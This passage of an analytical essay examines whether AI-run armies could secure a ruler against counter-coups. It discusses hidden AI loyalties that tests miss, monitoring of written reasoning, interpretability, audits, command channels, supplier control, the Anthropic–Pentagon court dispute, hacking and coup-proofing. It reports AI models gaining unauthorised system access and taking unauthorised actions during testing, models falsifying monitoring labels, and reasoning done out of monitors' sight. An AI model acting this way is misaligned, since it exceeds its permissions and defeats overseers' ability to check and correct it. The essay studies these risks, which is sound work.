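Such an AI would resemble an officer who dislikes the ruler but waits. As long as disobedience would fail, the officer behaves like a loyalist, so tests cannot tell the two apart. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls situations where an AI could successfully revolt "dangerous inputs". His plan for controlling an AI's motives starts with getting it to follow instructions where a revolt could not succeed. The difficulty is making sure it still follows them on dangerous inputs.

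While a ruler has enough human soldiers to defeat the machines, the machines may behave well because they are loyal or only because they are too weak to revolt. If the ruler then dismisses the soldiers, a revolt becomes possible for the first time, and nobody is left to stop it. Keeping a strong human army as a safeguard would bring back the danger of an ordinary coup, so the ruler again faces the guardianship dilemma, now with the machines as the guardians.

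Real incidents give some evidence of how likely such aims are, though they suggest something less dramatic than a plan to take power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In all four, the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blames weak operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

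These models went too far with tasks humans had given them, which is different from trying to take power. The same behavior could still endanger a ruler, because machines ordered to protect the palace at all costs might ignore a later order to let someone in or to let the ruler out.

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely training is to produce more ambitious aims. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and describes the existing debate as mostly qualitative. That debate includes Carlsmith's case that alien motives can be safe and Hubinger's worry about future systems.

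To verify that a machine has no such aims, a ruler would want to know what it is computing as well as what it does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Lindsey reports that this monitoring is becoming less useful because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

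Tools that read a model's internal activity could fill the gap, and Anthropic already uses some of them in its monitoring. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team has also turned away from its goal of fully explaining how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the same change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. A ruler in 2026 could not get a complete account of the machines' motives.

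Other AI systems could monitor the AI security forces, but the ruler would then have to trust those systems. Anthropic's list of case studies includes cases of models falsifying the labels used to monitor AI.

### A hundred units or one model

The three failures are worse than the disloyalty of a few officers because a robot army might run on copies of a single model. Officers differ from one another, but a fault in one copy is probably a fault in all of them.

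If each of 100 human units has a 5% chance of being disloyal in a crisis, independently of the others, five units defect on average. Ten or more defect about 3% of the time, and a majority practically never does. If 100 machine units all run one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model is disloyal, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no unit defects and a 5% chance that they all do. An army can survive the loss of five units, so the ruler is much safer with the human force, even though the average is the same.

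However, human units are not independent, because officers join the side they expect to win. Suppose that once ten of the 100 units have defected, the rest expect the ruler to lose and defect too. The 3% chance of ten defections then becomes a 3% chance of losing the entire army. If eight defections are enough, the chance rises to about 13%, which is higher than the machines' 5%.

| Force of 100 units | Ten or more defect | More than half defect |
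|---|---|---|
| Humans, independent | 3% | Practically 0% |
| Humans, all follow once ten defect | 3% | 3% |
| Humans, all follow once eight defect | 13% | 13% |
| Machines, one model | 5% | 5% |
| Machines, four independent models with 25 units each | 19% | 0.05% |

So correlation alone does not make machines the riskier choice. The comparison depends on how easily human defections spread, which varies between armies, and on the two 5% figures, which are invented. The true figure for machines could be far lower if training works well, or far higher if the supplier is an enemy.

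The last row of the table shows what the ruler would gain from using several suppliers. Forethought recommends the same practice to governments, but to stop any one person from using military AI in a coup. With four independent models, the chance of losing more than half the force almost disappears. But the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to 19%, and the ruler would then need the other three to defeat a quarter of the army. The models also might not be independent, because developers train on much of the same text, and Engels and Nanda show that one model can inherit habits from another.

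Copies of one model might also behave differently from each other. The test models that Lamerton and Roger built acted on their secret loyalty in only about 70% of the relevant conversations. If each of 100 disloyal machines independently turned on the ruler with that probability, about 70 would do so, and a majority would in practically every case.

A human mutiny usually starts slowly, because plotters have to recruit officers and wavering commanders wait for news. The ruler can use the delay to make arrests or offer promotions. Copies of one AI model with the same hidden disposition would not need to be recruited or wait for news. If the same signal or circumstance triggered all of them, they could all change sides at once.

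Uniformity also helps the ruler, because an audit of one machine applies to every copy. In a human army of 100 units, each unit has to be investigated separately, and the findings go out of date as people change their minds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being disloyal, and an audit with no false alarms catches a disloyal model 58% of the time, the best overall rate in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of disloyalty falls to about 2.2%. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 3.9%. More audits would help, but less than if their results were independent, since a fault that escapes one audit may escape the next for the same reason.

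A model that passed testing and really was loyal could stay loyal for as long as the ruler left it unchanged. But rival states would keep improving their own forces, so the ruler would have to replace the model from time to time, and each replacement could turn out to be disloyal. If the ruler adopted a new model every year, each with an independent 5% risk of disloyalty, the chance of at least one disloyal model within ten years would be about 40%. The ruler could reduce this risk by keeping a proven older model for longer, but the army would be weaker as a result.

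## Who actually controls the forces

The second half of premise 4 is that only the ruler can command the AI. This can fail even if the AI is perfectly obedient and has no hidden loyalties. The AI still needs some way to tell whose orders count, and someone else might use the ruler's command channel. They might also replace the software or shut the machines down.

Control here means the ability to get orders carried out, and authority means the right to give them. In a settled state the same people usually have both, but after a seizure of power they may not, because the seizure has shown that a title does not guarantee obedience.

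### An order that the army ignored

Pakistan's 1999 coup shows that an officer appointed to command an army may not control it. When Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif replaced General Pervez Musharraf as army chief with General Ziauddin Butt, Musharraf's supporters in the army refused Butt's orders. Within 17 hours, according to Sudduth, the army had taken over key state buildings across the country and removed Sharif.

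Sharif could give Butt the title of army chief, but Butt could command troops only if the generals below him passed on his orders. Each general had to decide whether to do so, and could see that others were refusing. Sharif was an elected prime minister, so a ruler who had just taken office by force would have had an even weaker claim to obedience. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira also dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly rebelled with his supporters.

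An automated army might have obeyed Butt. If the machines took orders only from the officer listed as army chief, Sharif could have transferred command in seconds by changing the entry to Butt, with no generals to refuse. But this would have worked only if Sharif controlled the list. If Musharraf had chosen the technicians who maintained it, they could have ignored Sharif's instruction or reversed the change an hour later, and every machine would have followed their version.

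### Rival armed units

Rulers who doubt that the army will obey them often build a second force outside its command, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is one of the main forms of coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, has studied whether counterbalancing the army with new forces protects rulers from coups. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about her book on the subject, she explains that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But the new forces can also breed resentment in the army and provoke coup attempts, and they make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. According to a Hamilton College summary of one of her conference papers, counterbalancing frequently provokes the coups it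 is meant to prevent.

A new guard force makes a ruler safer only if the drop in the success rate of coups outweighs the rise in attempts. About half of coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, so a ruler who faces a 10% chance of an attempt each year has a 5% yearly risk of overthrow. Suppose a new guard force cuts the success rate to 30%. If it also raises the chance of an attempt to 15%, the risk of overthrow falls to 4.5%, but if it raises that chance to 20%, the risk rises to 6%. These figures are invented, except for the starting success rate.

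A second force might stop a coup by making it harder for plotters in different forces to coordinate, or by giving some armed men a reason to fight back. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) compared the two using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies, and found that having a reason to fight back matters more. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, may fight because they expect to lose their jobs under the next ruler.

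Machines would resist a counter-coup if the ruler ordered them to, without needing a reason of their own. A machine guard could therefore be a better counterweight to the army than a human one, provided the ruler actually controlled it. But it would not reduce the army's resentment and might increase it, because officers could see the machines as replacements as well as rivals.

In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a counterweight to the army, out of militias that had fought for his government in Darfur. The RSF had its own commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, and its own sources of money, including gold. In April 2019, after months of protests, Dagalo turned against Bashir and joined the army in removing him. In October 2021 Dagalo and the army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, overthrew the civilian-led transitional government. Burhan led the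 ruling council, with Dagalo as his deputy.

In December 2022 both men signed an agreement to restore civilian rule and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years and the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on April 15, 2023, almost eighteen months after the joint coup. Burhan soon ordered the RSF to dissolve, and in May he dismissed Dagalo as his deputy, but the RSF kept fighting.

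This fits De Bruin's warning about civil war, although the RSF was far larger and more independent than most presidential guards. Burhan held the higher office, but he had never been able to make the RSF carry out an order that Dagalo opposed. The two men would have had the same dispute if they had commanded separate fleets of robots.

### Where someone could interrupt an order

At each point between the ruler giving an order and a machine carrying it out, someone might be able to redirect an AI-run force to their own purposes or disable it. Redirecting the force is harder and more dangerous to the ruler, but disabling it for one night could be enough for a coup to succeed if the plotters have some soldiers and the ruler no longer has any.

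| Point in the chain | Who could redirect the force | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Command credentials | Anyone who holds them or can issue new ones | Anyone who can cancel them |
| Software updates | Anyone who can install a different model | Anyone who can install a faulty one |
| Computing sites | Administrators who can alter the running system | Anyone who controls the building or its power supply |
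| Communications | Anyone whose messages the machines accept as genuine | Anyone who can cut or jam the links |
| Suppliers | Developers, through what they build into the model | Developers and parts makers, by withholding supplies |
| Maintenance | Technicians, a few machines at a time | Technicians, by delaying repairs |

**Credentials.** A machine identifies the ruler by proof such as a digital key, a code or a face, so it will accept orders from anyone who can produce that proof. The ruler also needs a backup in case the key is lost or the ruler falls ill. If nobody else can issue a new key, the army may have no commander while the ruler is in hospital. A deputy who can issue one has a way to take over the army and stands to gain from the ruler's illness. Kidnappers might also force the ruler to give orders, which no identity check would prevent.

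No ruler could personally direct thousands of machines, so someone or something else has to turn general orders into detailed ones. The ruler could have human officers each control part of the force, which brings back commanders with forces of their own. Or a single AI system could direct the other machines, but then whoever could alter that system would control them all.

**Communications and computing.** The ruler must decide in advance what a machine should do when it loses contact. If it stops, plotters can disable it by cutting the link. If it carries on with its last orders, the ruler cannot call it off or update its orders if the palace guard changes sides. A machine that runs its AI on board depends less on distant computers, but current frontier models need more computing power than a small drone can carry. If a force relied on a few data centres, they would be obvious targets for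 plotters, as radio stations were in earlier coups.

**People inside the supplier.** *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies first use their most advanced systems internally, where some individuals have privileged access. It recommends rules on who may use these systems and for what. Without such rules, an executive or engineer could have better AI than the ruler does, as well as detailed knowledge of the model that runs the ruler's army.

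An AI force may still depend on far fewer people than a human army does. Suppose 120 people have access to some critical part of the AI system, while a human army has 500 officers who command units. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of turning on the ruler in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 11% for the first group and 39% for the second. The ruler could also watch 120 people much more closely. But some of the 120 would be more dangerous than any colonel, because an administrator who can install a new model might need nobody else, while most of the officers could do little unless others followed them.

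### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US courts have already heard a dispute over how much control a supplier keeps over military AI. The dispute involved an elected government and a language model rather than a new dictator and a robot army, but the courts had to examine several of the same points in the chain of control.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its executives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if the company didn't agree within three days, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense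 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it.

The Pentagon warned in its written justification that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), finding it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also could not see what users asked Claude. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon.

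The government then changed its argument. On March 17 a senior Pentagon official declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later the same official discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's later filings in California warned of a "poisoned" new version. But Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon was still claiming that the company might shut Claude off at any time.

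Updates are a more plausible danger than a remote off switch. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each update is a new model that replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the companies that host the model test each version before anyone uses it in operations. This gives the Pentagon a chance to reject a suspicious model, but tests can miss a well-hidden loyalty.

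On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found nothing to suggest that the company would sabotage its own model. She also noted that many other technology suppliers could try to secretly add unwanted functions in an update. This helped Anthropic's case because it meant the company posed no special danger, but a ruler who had to rely on one of those suppliers would still have reason to worry.

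On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding a parallel exclusion under another law. The decision relied on influence that Anthropic had openly exercised before delivery. The company trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority accepted that this was enough to make Claude a national security risk under the statute.

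The vote was 2–1. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The two rulings may differ partly because they rest on different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower meaning.

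Neither ruling has settled the matter. The California decision gave Anthropic a permanent injunction and cancelled the first exclusion (Gellis and Masnick 2026, *supply chain risk*), and it was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

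The courts disagreed about the law, but their findings suggest that a supplier can still influence what a model does after losing all access to it, through the training it has already done. A ruler could cut every link to the company and still be left with its restrictions. Training them out or changing supplier takes time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though it had other suppliers and Claude was not commanding its troops.

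A dictator could use options that the Pentagon did not, such as seizing the company, copying its models and arresting its executives. But he would still need people who understood the models well enough to change them, and engineers working under threat might do the work badly on purpose. He would have some difficulty telling sabotage from an honest mistake.

### One command channel or several

A ruler who wanted to avoid what happened to Sharif and Burhan could put every machine under a single command channel, leaving no second force and no doubt about which orders counted. But anyone who captured that channel would control the whole army. Plotters might need to seize only one room, while Musharraf's supporters had to occupy buildings across Pakistan.

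Forethought recommends that governments let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that orders pass through several officials or need their approval, possibly with a veto for judges. These measures are meant to stop a head of state from seizing power, but they could also protect a ruler from someone with a stolen key.

Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing the key to plotters during a crisis and a 10% chance of failing to approve a genuine order, because they refuse or nobody can reach them. The results below assume these chances are independent.

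| Who must approve an order | Plotters capture enough keys | A genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five people | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five people | Practically 0% | 41% |
| The ruler and any two of four others | 0.07% | 10% |

Requiring any three of five keys looks best if the keyholders act independently, as the calculation assumes, because it is then much safer than a single key in both respects. But people who share power after a coup talk to each other, and under this rule any three who agree can command the entire army without the ruler. They would not have to steal anything or persuade any soldiers.

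The last rule prevents that by requiring the ruler's approval for every order. The other four officials cannot use the machines against the ruler, but any three of them can stop the ruler from using the machines at all. They might do so to bargain for money, posts or a change of policy, or to let someone else's counter-coup succeed. An army has the same power when it stands aside during an uprising. This power is less dangerous than the power to attack, but it means the ruler still depends on the approval of two officials.

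A ruler could remove the need for approval in an emergency, when delay is most dangerous. But this would restore a single point of control, the emergency channel, which plotters would try to capture.

Dividing the force among several suppliers has a similar drawback. If each supplier provides a quarter of the machines, none can take over the whole army through its own products, and each knows that the ruler could buy elsewhere. Hegseth used that threat against Anthropic. However, a supplier whose machines guard the capital can do more harm than one whose machines patrol a desert, and a ruler cannot quickly replace a quarter of an army. If all the machines take orders through one shared system, control of that system matters more than the number of suppliers.

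None of these arrangements gives the ruler both full command and full safety from capture, so the best choice depends on which danger is greater. A ruler with ambitious partners has reason to prefer a single key and guard it well, while one with trustworthy partners but weak networks has more to gain from dividing the key.

### Cheaper hacking

Plotters without a key or an ally inside the supplier might still hack into military systems. Forethought describes how someone with far better hacking ability than everyone else could disable some of a country's military machines and take control of others. This would not be enough for a coup today, because armed forces still consist mostly of people, but it could be once autonomous machines do most of the fighting.

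If a single AI project designed most of an army's machines in a hurry, it might reuse the same software across drones, vehicles and communications. Forethought warns that a few vulnerabilities could then compromise most of the force. A human army is harder to subvert this way, because the same bribe is unlikely to work on every officer.

Hacking would also help plotters hide, because a plan that needs three programmers is harder to discover than one that needs thirty colonels. AI surveillance of the officer corps would do little to expose such a plan, especially if the programmers were abroad.

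Plotters could also use hacking to bluff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers tend to join the side they expect to win, so the bluff could work even if the plotters controlled no weapons. It would be less effective if officers knew that someone could tamper with the system, or had another way to check whether the message was true.

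The same tools help rulers, who can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. According to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, which deployed its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed US officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company. A ruler with early access to such a model would have a head start on finding and repairing flaws.

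In an invented example, an automated force has 20 serious flaws, and the ruler's team has a certain probability of finding and repairing each one. The plotters look for the same flaws and need only one that the ruler's team has missed.

| Chance that the ruler repairs each flaw | Chance that the plotters find each flaw | Chance that the plotters get in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
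| 99% | 50% | 10% |

If only the plotters get better tools, their chance of breaking in rises from 18% to 64%. If the ruler's tools improve too, the chance can fall below 18%. So easier hacking does not necessarily favour counter-coups, and much depends on who has the better AI and who gets it first. The example treats each flaw separately, which favours the ruler, because similar AI systems may overlook the same flaws.

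The old government's technicians would know the weak points of many of the networks a new ruler inherits, because they built them. Some may have fled or joined the opposition. The ruler could dismiss those who stayed, but then fewer people would know how to repair the networks. Buying help from the best AI supplier would solve part of this problem, but it would also give the supplier's staff, or anyone who could read the AI's findings, a list of the army's weaknesses before the ruler had repaired them.

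## Whether the machines are in place before the danger comes

Even loyal, well-guarded machines can't protect a ruler from a counter-coup that happens before they are in place. Premise 3 is that AI can do the work of soldiers, police and guards, and premise 5 is that it has fully replaced them before anyone can mount a counter-coup. How hard premise 5 is to meet depends on whether the ruler automates the forces before or after seizing power.

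### Two orders of events

In Forethought's military scenario, the military buys robot soldiers before the seizure of power, and these might carry out a head of state's illegal orders. If they had replaced all the human troops and the head of state used them to seize power, premise 5 would hold from the first day, because the officers who might have led a counter-coup would no longer command anyone. But only someone who already holds high office, or who can take over machines that others have bought, could seize power this way.

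Automating first also makes the dangerous period start earlier. Officers may see that the robots will make them powerless and act against the head of state before any seizure. They would find this hard to justify, since buying weapons is legal and some of them may have asked for the robots.

Forethought also considers a leader who starts with human supporters and later replaces them with machines. Most past coup leaders would have had to do it this way, because they had only human troops when they seized power. Until the replacement, such a ruler has to govern with the help of armed people he plans to dismiss.

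A mixture may be more likely than either. An army might already have many machines when someone seizes power, but still need people to run them.

### What machines could do by late 2026

The war in Ukraine gives the best public evidence of what unmanned forces can do. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority are simple supply runs. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a unit that operates these robots. Small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back.

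Robots attack much less often. Ukrainian soldiers had carried out dozens of robot assaults by September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In these assaults, a person aims and fires the robot's gun remotely.

In early November, Russian sources described a much larger attack near the town of Lyman, with 28 armed robots. According to their account in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 robots carried anti-tank weapons, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were meant to drive up to Russian positions and explode. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building ground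 robots by the tens of thousands.

Most of these machines replace soldiers at the front but still need soldiers to operate them, so a ruler who used them would still depend on those soldiers.

Autonomy would remove the operators too, but it is at an early stage. In late November a Ukrainian regiment reported the first autonomous combat mission by a ground robot, which covered nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* explains that soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to make a three-dimensional map. The robot then followed a set path and used its cameras and sensors to detect obstacles. This freed its operators to watch for mines and enemy drones, and made the robot less dependent on a satellite link, which plotters might cut.

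Robots also wear out and get destroyed. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, perhaps because it defines a hit differently. On either count, an army that relies on robots needs a steady supply of new ones or enough soldiers to take over, and keeping those soldiers would leave the ruler open to an ordinary coup.

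### Holding a city

A new ruler's main task is usually to control a capital, which differs from fighting along a front. Machines are well suited to part of that task. Rebels often have to move troops to the palace or the broadcaster, and drones that can keep supply trucks off the roads in eastern Ukraine could also stop a column of armoured vehicles. But the rebels might have drones too, since the army would use them most.

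After the fighting, somebody has to occupy the buildings. In one recent operation in the Donetsk region, drones destroyed Russian fortifications on a hill, and then human special forces took it (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Special Forces Seize Strategic High Ground in Donetsk*). A ministry is harder to take than a hill because the ruler wants to keep the building intact and the staff alive.

Arrests may be harder still. Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones, but they were trying to give themselves up. To arrest a colonel hiding in a block of flats, a robot would have to climb the stairs, open doors, pick out the right man and restrain him without killing his neighbours. A ruler who could only kill suspects would learn nothing from them about the rest of the plot and give every other suspect a reason to fight.

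Guarding a site is continuous work. Ukraine's VATAG, a heavy ground robot, can run for up to 12 hours without stopping, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours*. A robot standing guard uses less energy than a moving one, but someone still has to refuel or recharge it, clean its sensors and repair it.

| Task | What machines could do by late 2026 | What still needed people |
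|---|---|---|
| Destroying vehicles and positions | Most of the dangerous part | Choosing targets and steering most machines |
| Carrying supplies | Tens of thousands of trips a month | Loading, planning and repairs |
| Travelling alone | Nearly 20 km on a mapped route | Mapping the route and watching for threats |
| Occupying buildings | Firing in support, watching entrances | Searching rooms and dealing with the staff |
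| Making arrests | Finding and following suspects | Entering homes and taking people away alive |
| Guarding sites | Watching and shooting | Checking visitors, refuelling and maintenance |

Nobody has yet tried to hold a city with machines alone, so the last three rows are partly judged from what the machines do elsewhere. Premise 3 was therefore false for a whole security force at the end of 2026, though already true for some jobs within one.

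This may soon change. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. It also cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, which could eventually fall below $1 if production increased greatly. But it added that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Robot use in Ukraine is growing rapidly, but mostly for supply runs, so it is weak evidence of when robots will be able to make arrests.

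### When officers would strike first

Until machines can do all these jobs, anyone who seizes power will need people. Those people may realise that the ruler plans to replace them. Sudduth's two-period model of purges helps show when they would rebel.

In that model, officers strike now if their present chance of success, p₁, is higher than the chance that a purge of severity c would leave them later:

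p₁ > p₂ / (1 + c).

Here p₂ is their later chance without a purge. If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.4, a purge at c = 1 halves the later chance to 0.2, and they tolerate any purge up to that level.

The officers' chance of winning a later coup matters even if they never attempt one, because it determines how much the ruler has to pay them. A successful coup is worth π to them, and π is less than 1 because fighting destroys part of the prize. In the second period the ruler offers just enough to make a coup not worth attempting. If π is 0.8, the officers receive 0.32 when their chance is 40%, and 0.16 if the purge cuts it to 20%. The purge saves the ruler 0.16, so it is worthwhile only if the ruler loses less than that by carrying it out.

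Replacing every officer with a machine is like making c infinitely large. The officers' chance of a successful coup later falls to zero, and so does their pay. Waiting is then worth nothing to them, so in Sudduth's model they should attempt a coup now, even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

This conclusion depends on how the model treats failure. Officers who attempt a coup and fail get zero, the same as officers who wait and lose their jobs to machines. Real plotters often face prison or execution. An extension, which is not part of Sudduth's model, is to add a cost of failure F. Officers who face complete replacement then strike only if

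p₁π − (1 − p₁)F > 0, or p₁ > F / (π + F).

With a prize of 0.8 and F = 0.4, the officers attempt a coup only if p₁ is above one third. Officers with a 20% chance of success would now accept complete replacement, because a coup would be worth 0.16 − 0.32 = −0.16 to them.

A threat to replace everyone is most likely to provoke a coup when officers are already strong. A ruler who has just led a successful coup may be able to attempt this, because officers who saw that coup succeed expect others to stay loyal. An heir who has not shown that kind of support is in a worse position to try.

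### Secrecy, payoffs, speed and gradual replacement

The ruler can raise the threshold by making waiting more attractive. If waiting is worth w, officers strike when p₁ is above (w + F)/(π + F). The table keeps the prize at 0.8 and assumes that officers would have a 40% chance of succeeding later if the ruler left them alone.

| What officers expect | Cost of a failed coup | Value of waiting | They strike if their chance is above |
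|---|---|---|---|
| Complete replacement, no punishment for a failed coup | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Complete replacement | 0.4 | 0 | 33% |
| A 50% chance of complete replacement | 0.4 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Complete replacement with a pension | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Complete replacement followed by prison | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0% |

Secrecy helps less than one might expect. Even if officers knew nothing of the plan, the threshold would rise only to 40%, because those who expect to grow weaker would still have a reason to strike. Some scholars, including Svolik, think rulers weaken their rivals mainly in secret. Sudduth replies that purges are usually public, often deliberately. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting.

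A ruler may find it easier to disguise the purpose of acquiring machines than the purpose of a purge. An order for combat robots looks the same whether he plans to use them against a neighbour's army or against his own officers. His purpose would become clear once the robots started guarding the palace instead of the border.

**Payoffs** work better in the table, but only if officers believe they will get the money. In Sudduth's model the ruler pays officers only because they could rebel, so a ruler with a complete machine army has no reason to keep paying pensions. He could pay in advance, perhaps into foreign accounts, but plotters who won would keep that money. Assuming that plotters who fail lose it, an advance payment of 0.2 raises the threshold only to about 43%. Sudduth also notes that bargaining can break down when a large shift in power happens quickly, since the ruler may be unable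 to pay officers enough now to make up for what they are about to lose.

Speed would help a new ruler most if it left officers no time to act. Robots could shorten the delay before a purge takes effect, since they have no loyalty to a dismissed commander. But Musharraf's supporters in Pakistan needed only 17 hours to remove a prime minister. To act faster than that, the ruler would need machines already in the barracks, with their software ready and people trained to maintain them. Most of the automation would therefore have to be done before the seizure.

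Gradually replacing officers with machines does not protect the new ruler if the officers can see that they will eventually be replaced. They would do best to strike at the start, when their chance of success is highest. Gradual replacement can work if each officer hopes to be among those who stay.

Suppose a coup has a 40% chance of success, which makes it worth 0.08 to an officer whose post is worth 0.2. If he knows he will lose the post, he joins the coup. But if the ruler replaces a quarter of the army and he thinks his own risk is 25%, waiting is worth 0.15, so he stays loyal. Once enough machines have arrived to cut the chance of success to 30%, a coup is worth −0.04. By then, even an officer who is certain to lose his post does better by leaving quietly.

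The officers' mistake in this example is that each looks only at his own immediate risk. They could avoid it by agreeing early to resist, but that would require trust among them, which a ruler could make harder to build by repeatedly changing the order of replacement. Replacing the officers also takes time, during which the ruler still needs those who remain.

The last row of the table shows how a ruler can spoil any of these plans. If officers expect prison whether or not they rebel, the threat of prison no longer deters them. A ruler who wants to replace an army peacefully has to convince its officers that they will be safe afterwards, when they can no longer defend themselves.

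### What happened after past purges

The record of purges supports part of this reasoning. In Sudduth's data, rulers who took power in a coup are more likely than other dictators to purge the military during roughly their first five years, and the difference is largest at the start. Other dictators are least likely to purge just after taking office. Rulers also purge more, and remove more senior officers, when their risk of being overthrown is lower than usual for their country. We would expect this if rulers wait until officers are too weak to resist.

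Sudduth excludes the punishment of officers who fought against the coup, and her result holds when she also excludes purges of officers tied to the old government. The pattern therefore includes rulers who turned on people who had helped them, and is not simply revenge on the losing side.

However, an ordinary purge creates supporters as well as enemies, because when a ruler dismisses a general, another officer gets the job. Nobody in the army gains if a machine gets it instead, so officers' tolerance of many past purges is weak evidence that they would tolerate complete replacement by machines.

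Large, violent purges are also rare at the start. *Purging Militaries*, which covers 1,007 purges between 1965 and 2005, finds that most leaders never carried out a violent one. Military and rebel leaders who lasted more than ten years used violent purges much more. Rulers may need to consolidate power before attempting such a purge, or the kind of ruler who survives for ten years may be better at violence. If the first explanation is right, a new ruler could not simply arrest the whole officer corps to make room for machines.

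Some rulers misjudged how strong their officers were. In Uganda, Idi Amin helped Milton Obote take full power in 1966, and Obote later made him commander of the army. When Obote tried to weaken him, Amin overthrew him in January 1971, while Obote was abroad at a Commonwealth summit. In the model, p₁ was high because most of the army supported Amin. He expected his chance to be much lower later, so he had strong reason to act at once.

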